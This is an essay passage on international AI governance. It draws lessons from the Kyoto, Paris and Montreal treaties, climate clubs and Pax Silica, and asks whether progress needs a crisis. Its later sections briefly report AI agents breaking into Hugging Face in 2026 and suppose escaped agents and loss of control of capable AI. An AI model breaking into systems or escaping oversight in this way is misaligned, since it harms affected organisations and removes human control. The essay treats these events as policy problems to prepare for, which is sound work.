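The UN climate convention of 1992 is a framework convention, a treaty in which governments agree on aims and procedures and leave specific duties to later agreements called protocols. Its members promised to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate, report their emissions and meet regularly. Rich countries also accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but this was not a firm duty. Membership required little, and nearly every country joined. American emissions were more than a tenth higher in 2000 than in 1990, so the aim did little to restrain the largest emitter of the time. The convention did give later negotiators a permanent forum and an agreed way of counting emissions.

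The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding limits, but only for industrialised countries, which had to bring their combined emissions in 2008–2012 to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels. China and other developing countries had no targets. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted them, and the United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. Canada avoided this penalty by giving notice of withdrawal in December 2011, when its emissions were far above its target and its environment minister put the cost of staying at 14 billion Canadian dollars. The treaty had no penalty for leaving, so the penalty for missing a target applied only to countries that stayed.

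All 36 countries that took full part met their targets, according to *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016). But nine of them needed to buy credits for cuts made elsewhere, and the collapse of Soviet-era industry had made the targets easy for much of eastern Europe. A better measure is how emissions compare with what they would have been without the treaty. *The Kyoto Protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) estimated that the treaty lowered members' emissions by about 7%. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) found a similar fall in members' domestic emissions but none in the emissions caused by their consumption, because they imported more carbon-intensive goods. Part of the apparent success may therefore have come from emissions moving to countries without targets.

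The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each state choose its own target. Every five years, a member must submit a pledge that goes further than its last one. It reports on its progress every two years, and experts from other countries review the report. Members are legally required to submit a pledge but not to fulfill it, and the committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone. Nearly every country joined, but by the end of September 2025 only 60 members had submitted new targets for 2035, which were due in February.

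The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming this century if countries carry out their pledges in full, and 2.8°C under current policies. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, projections were 3 to 3.5°C. It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the agreement. Solar power became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2023, largely because of subsidies and factories that governments and companies had started before 2015.

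The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. That month, President Trump also ordered the government to withdraw from the 1992 convention and the IPCC. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after formal notice. The Environment Programme estimated that the American exit from Paris would add about 0.1°C to its warming projection. No other country had followed when that exit took effect, so an agreement with weak duties at least survived the loss of its most powerful member.

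A Kyoto-style treaty for AI would set binding limits for a few leading states. If it covered only the United States and Europe, developers could avoid the limits by moving their work to other countries, as manufacturers could under Kyoto. This would be a bigger problem for AI, because renting a foreign data centre is much easier than moving a steelworks. A treaty that covered only the United States and China would work better at first, since they build most frontier models.

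In a treaty modeled on the Paris Agreement, each government would publish what it requires of its own developers. A government might pledge that an outside institute will test every frontier model for 30 days before release, then report how many models companies released and how many the institute tested. Governments would have to revise their pledges perhaps every six months, because the Paris Agreement's five-year interval is far too long for AI. The American and Chinese governments could both join without accepting each other's rules. But they could also pledge only what they had already planned to do, in which case neither would gain much reason to trust the other.

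### Why the ozone treaty did better

Governments also began with a framework convention on the ozone layer, in 1985. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, and later tightened this to an almost complete ban. Every UN member now belongs to the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. CFCs also warm the planet. *The Importance of the Montreal Protocol in Protecting Climate* (Velders and colleagues, 2007) estimated that by 2010 the protocol would reduce warming emissions by five to six times as much as Kyoto's first targets were meant to.

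Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. A country that stayed out would therefore lose more customers and suppliers as more countries joined. In 1990, rich members also set up a fund that pays the extra costs of switching away from these chemicals in developing countries, which got ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after negotiators had agreed on the fund, and no member has ever left.

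Companies could also replace CFCs with other chemicals at a tolerable price. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the benefits to Americans, mostly from fewer skin cancers, would far exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone. As in a version of the earlier ten-country game where a cut costs a country less than it gains, the United States, the largest producer, had little reason to free-ride.

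Scientists can also detect some cheating on the protocol. Each government reports how much of each chemical its companies produce, import and export, and these totals can be checked against measurements of the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted.

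Governments could copy the trade rule for AI by selling advanced chips only to countries that accept agreed precautions. They could copy the fund by paying for testing institutes and access to safe models in poorer countries. But there is no good substitute for the most capable AI. Existing models and specialised systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, could provide part of the benefit, but a government that wants military superiority or an automated research industry will not accept them as substitutes. Better methods of controlling AI would do more to solve this problem than any treaty clause, because they would let a country have powerful systems without much of the risk.

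### Three treaties for AI

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper from a Canadian research institute, proposes the 1992 model with one important change. Governments would agree on broad aims, such as sharing AI's benefits and reducing its global risks, but would start work on a first protocol about catastrophic risk at the same time. Cass-Beggs and colleagues worry that such risks could arise within a few years, so they do not want a long gap between principles and duties.

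The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems with negligible global risk would need no international rules. Developers of riskier ones would need a licence that meets common standards, including security against theft. Only a joint international laboratory could build systems in the next tier, and nobody could build those in the highest tier until better safeguards existed. Political leaders would decide how much risk to tolerate, and scientists would then judge which systems exceed that limit. Nuclear regulators set a similar limit, typically requiring the yearly chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000.

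This separates questions of value from questions of fact, but it requires an estimate of the risk. Where scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use the most cautious reasonable estimate. Researchers' estimates differ so widely that governments would probably argue about which ones are reasonable. A state that wanted to build a particular system would have a strong reason to call the highest estimate unreasonable.

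Countries have signed only one of the three texts, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, but any country may apply to join the convention. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024. The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members, which had not happened by the end of 2025.

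The convention would require members to make sure that public authorities respect human rights when they use AI, for example by letting people challenge decisions that seriously affect them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that the convention could apply to frontier models, but that each country can decide how it applies to private companies. Members do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence. These exceptions made the text easier to sign, but they leave out many of the activities that could cause a catastrophe.

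A third proposal would stop frontier development altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a ban that could last decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Nearly every other state would therefore have to join or face pressure to stop.

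The ban would make it illegal to train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the proposed limit. People could keep using existing models like this one, but nobody could train another at that scale.

Inspectors would count chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each H100 performed 10¹⁵ calculations a second, 16 would have to run continuously for about two years to reach the legal limit on training. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the calculations needed for a given ability by a factor of three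 every year. After four years at that rate, the same 16 chips could take about nine days to train a model as capable as one trained at the limit today.

The agreement would therefore restrict research on better algorithms too. Inspectors would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills and check that approved training runs use no new methods. Verifying what a researcher is thinking about is much harder than counting chips, so this is probably the weakest part of the plan. Even with a rigorous chip count, a secret group of 20 people could make a discovery that leaves the count far less useful.

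| | Framework convention with a safety protocol | Council of Europe convention | Superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | A core group at first, eventually every state | Five ratifying signatories, including three Council members | The US and China first, then nearly every state |
| What members promise | Shared aims, then licences, a joint laboratory or a ban, depending on the risk | To protect human rights in governments' use of AI, and to address private use in a way each member chooses | To prevent large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence |
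| What others count or inspect | Licences, AI facilities and computing power | Members' own reports | Chips, data centres, training runs and researchers' work |
| What a state loses by leaving | A say in decisions and, if the danger is high, access to computing power | A say in the members' meetings | Access to AI chips, and possibly trade |

Leaving would have very different consequences under the three texts. A member of the Council of Europe convention could leave with a few months' notice and face little beyond criticism. The superintelligence treaty bars countries outside it from owning or operating AI chips that could help build superintelligence if unsupervised. A member that left would come under this rule and might face sanctions, or stronger measures if it resumed dangerous work. This is a much harsher version of the Montreal trade rule. The threat would be credible against a small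 state, but China could make some of its own chips and the United States designs most of the world's best ones, so neither could easily force the other to stay.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They also concede that neither government is worried enough to agree to it, so they describe a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building. The early stages are more plausible than the full plan, and governments could count chips for other purposes even if they never agreed to a ban.

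### Clubs that make outsiders pay

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to stop free riding without a world authority. A group of countries would each keep a minimum price on carbon and charge the same tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into a product, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

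He tested this in a model of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club was stable. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100, even a 10% tariff was not enough to keep every region in the club.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a country exports $200 billion of goods a year to the club, and a carbon price of $25 a tonne would lead it to cut 30 million tonnes of emissions a year. The cuts would range in cost from almost nothing to $25 a tonne, for a total of about $375 million a year. If the country stayed out, a 2% tariff could cost its exporters up to $4 billion a year, so it joins. At a carbon price of $100, it would cut four times as much at four times the average cost, for a total of $6 billion a year, and would do better to stay out and pay the tariff.

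An AI club could offer members advanced chips, access to the best models and a large market in return for agreed precautions. By the same reasoning, it should attract more countries if the precautions are moderate. A developer would lose some sales during a month of outside testing, but probably fewer than if it lost the American or European market. A leading AI power would lose far more from a ban on frontier training, and no realistic tariff would outweigh that loss.

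Nordhaus also assumed that trade law would protect the club from retaliation, but an AI club could not count on this. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for chips and many other products. A club without China could still raise standards among its members and suppliers, but it might face a rival club with different standards.

### Is Pax Silica such a club?

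Pax Silica is the closest thing to an AI club that governments have formed. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Australia, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Singapore and Israel to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that it had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by the middle of 2026, and that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

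On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the seven founders. A News reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the participants declare a "common understanding" that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure is essential to economic security. Sensitive technology includes software and knowledge whose theft would give hostile actors a military advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and data networks.

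The ten governments therefore agree mostly on the danger of losing technology to an adversary. Their declaration has no tests for frontier models, no capability thresholds and no duty to report an escaped agent. In June, 35 countries signed an earlier Pax Silica declaration that committed them to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

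American officials have described the purpose of Pax Silica in two ways. At the launch, the State Department said it was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies* (2025). Jacob Helberg, the official in charge of it, told an audience at the Hudson Institute that America would win the AI race, partly by making American-led systems the global default and partly by securing its supply chains. Both statements can be sincere, but a Chinese official who read Helberg's remarks would have little reason to believe the State Department's assurance.

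The day after the San Francisco signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA. China has an obvious interest in objecting, since the group wants to protect its technology from countries like China. But Pax Silica is more closed than Nordhaus's club, which any country could enter by adopting the carbon price. The San Francisco signatories call themselves "aligned partners", and their declaration names no safety measure that China could adopt to gain access to chips. Exclusion therefore gives China a reason to build its own chips but no reason to use them more carefully.

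Pax Silica could still reduce some risks. Better protection against theft would help keep dangerous models from criminals as well as rival states. A larger American lead might also leave more time for caution, because in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader drops precautions when a rival is close behind. But the lead would help only if the United States used it to be more cautious, and Trump has said the country will not slow down.

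Pax Silica's signatories could make the group more useful for safety without admitting China. Tulsa Today lists five planned working groups, including one on AI security and resilience, and six of the ten countries already belong to the international network of government testers. That working group could require an outside test of any model that runs in a member's critical infrastructure. Members could also keep a shared register of advanced chips, which inspectors would need under almost any later agreement. If members then offered China some chips in return for similar tests and records, the group would begin to work like Nordhaus's club.

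Even the competitive purpose is difficult to coordinate. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (December 2026) reported that the Netherlands and France strongly opposed an American bill to tighten sales of Dutch chipmaking machines to China. If the Netherlands, a member of Pax Silica, resists losing Chinese customers for the sake of American strategy, the group would probably also struggle to agree on trade penalties for safety.

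### Does progress need a crisis?

If rival governments will not accept duties now, a disaster might change their minds. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, argue that rapid progress may be possible only when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious to ignore. They do not want a crisis, but they want governments to have draft treaties, emergency powers and channels of communication ready to make use of one if it comes.

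The financial crisis of 2007–08 shows that governments can act together quickly without a binding agreement. Banks failed in all the major economies at about the same time, so each government had a reason to cooperate. Regulators understood how losses spread from bank to bank, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and staff to act. The G20 became the main forum for economic policy, and governments created the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules on how much capital banks must hold. These rules, known as Basel III, are standards that national regulators put into law, not a treaty. The largest banks also now face closer supervision once they pass a set score, which is similar to a capability threshold for AI.

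The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is weaker evidence. Malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but Wilkinson and colleagues find that the attack produced little international governance, because no institution had the authority or a plan. They credit WannaCry with clarifying which cyberattacks states should regard as unacceptable, though governments had begun writing rules on this at the UN by 2015.

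COVID-19 was far deadlier than either but led to much less cooperation than its scale would suggest. Governments blamed each other for the outbreak and competed for vaccines, while the World Health Organization lacked the power to enforce anything. The later Pandemic Agreement leaves important guidance non-binding or missing. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is more likely to produce lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms the major powers about equally, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions are already in place.

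The AI incidents of summer 2026 met few of these conditions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the known damage fell mainly on one company, and the Medicare intrusion affected Australia. Neither caused the Chinese government a comparable loss. The cause of the break-in was also not fully clear, since the UN panel gave two readings of it. Government testing institutes existed, but they had no joint emergency powers.

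Within four months of the break-in, leaders had signed the September call, companies had joined the Paris Call, and the United States and China had announced a channel for incident warnings. None of these steps created a binding duty, whereas the nuclear notification convention did so within five months of Chernobyl. The difference fits the Chatham House argument but supports it only weakly, because almost any theory would predict a smaller response to a break-in than to a nuclear disaster.

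The history of the ozone layer counts against the claim that rapid progress needs a crisis. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, which alarmed the public, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had firmly established the hole's cause and before it had done much visible harm to people. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves mention the protocol's 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. American officials had drafted an amendment years earlier, but governments adopted one only when enough of them agreed, and that kind of political change can happen without a disaster.

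A crisis may also come too late. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to stop AI development before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another. More countries might also have large stocks of chips by then, some in secret facilities. Governments could rescue banks and rewrite the rules after the financial crisis, but they might not be able to recover from losing control of a very capable AI system.

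A crisis would not necessarily make rivals more cooperative. Chinese leaders who mistook an escaped AI agent for an American attack might put more money into their own military AI, and American leaders might respond to a similar incident by tightening chip controls. Even if both governments knew the incident was an accident, the country with fewer losses could see a chance to move ahead. Governments would then respond more as they did to COVID-19 than as they did to the financial crisis.

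These objections do not weaken the case for preparing drafts in advance. Drafts would be useful whether an accident, an election or new evidence led governments to change course. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest dividing agreements into separate parts so that governments can choose the ones that fit the event. One part might require governments to warn each other of an escaped AI agent, another to pause similar training runs for 30 days, and a third to admit outside investigators. Officials could settle the details now and leave their leaders to decide when to bring each part into force.
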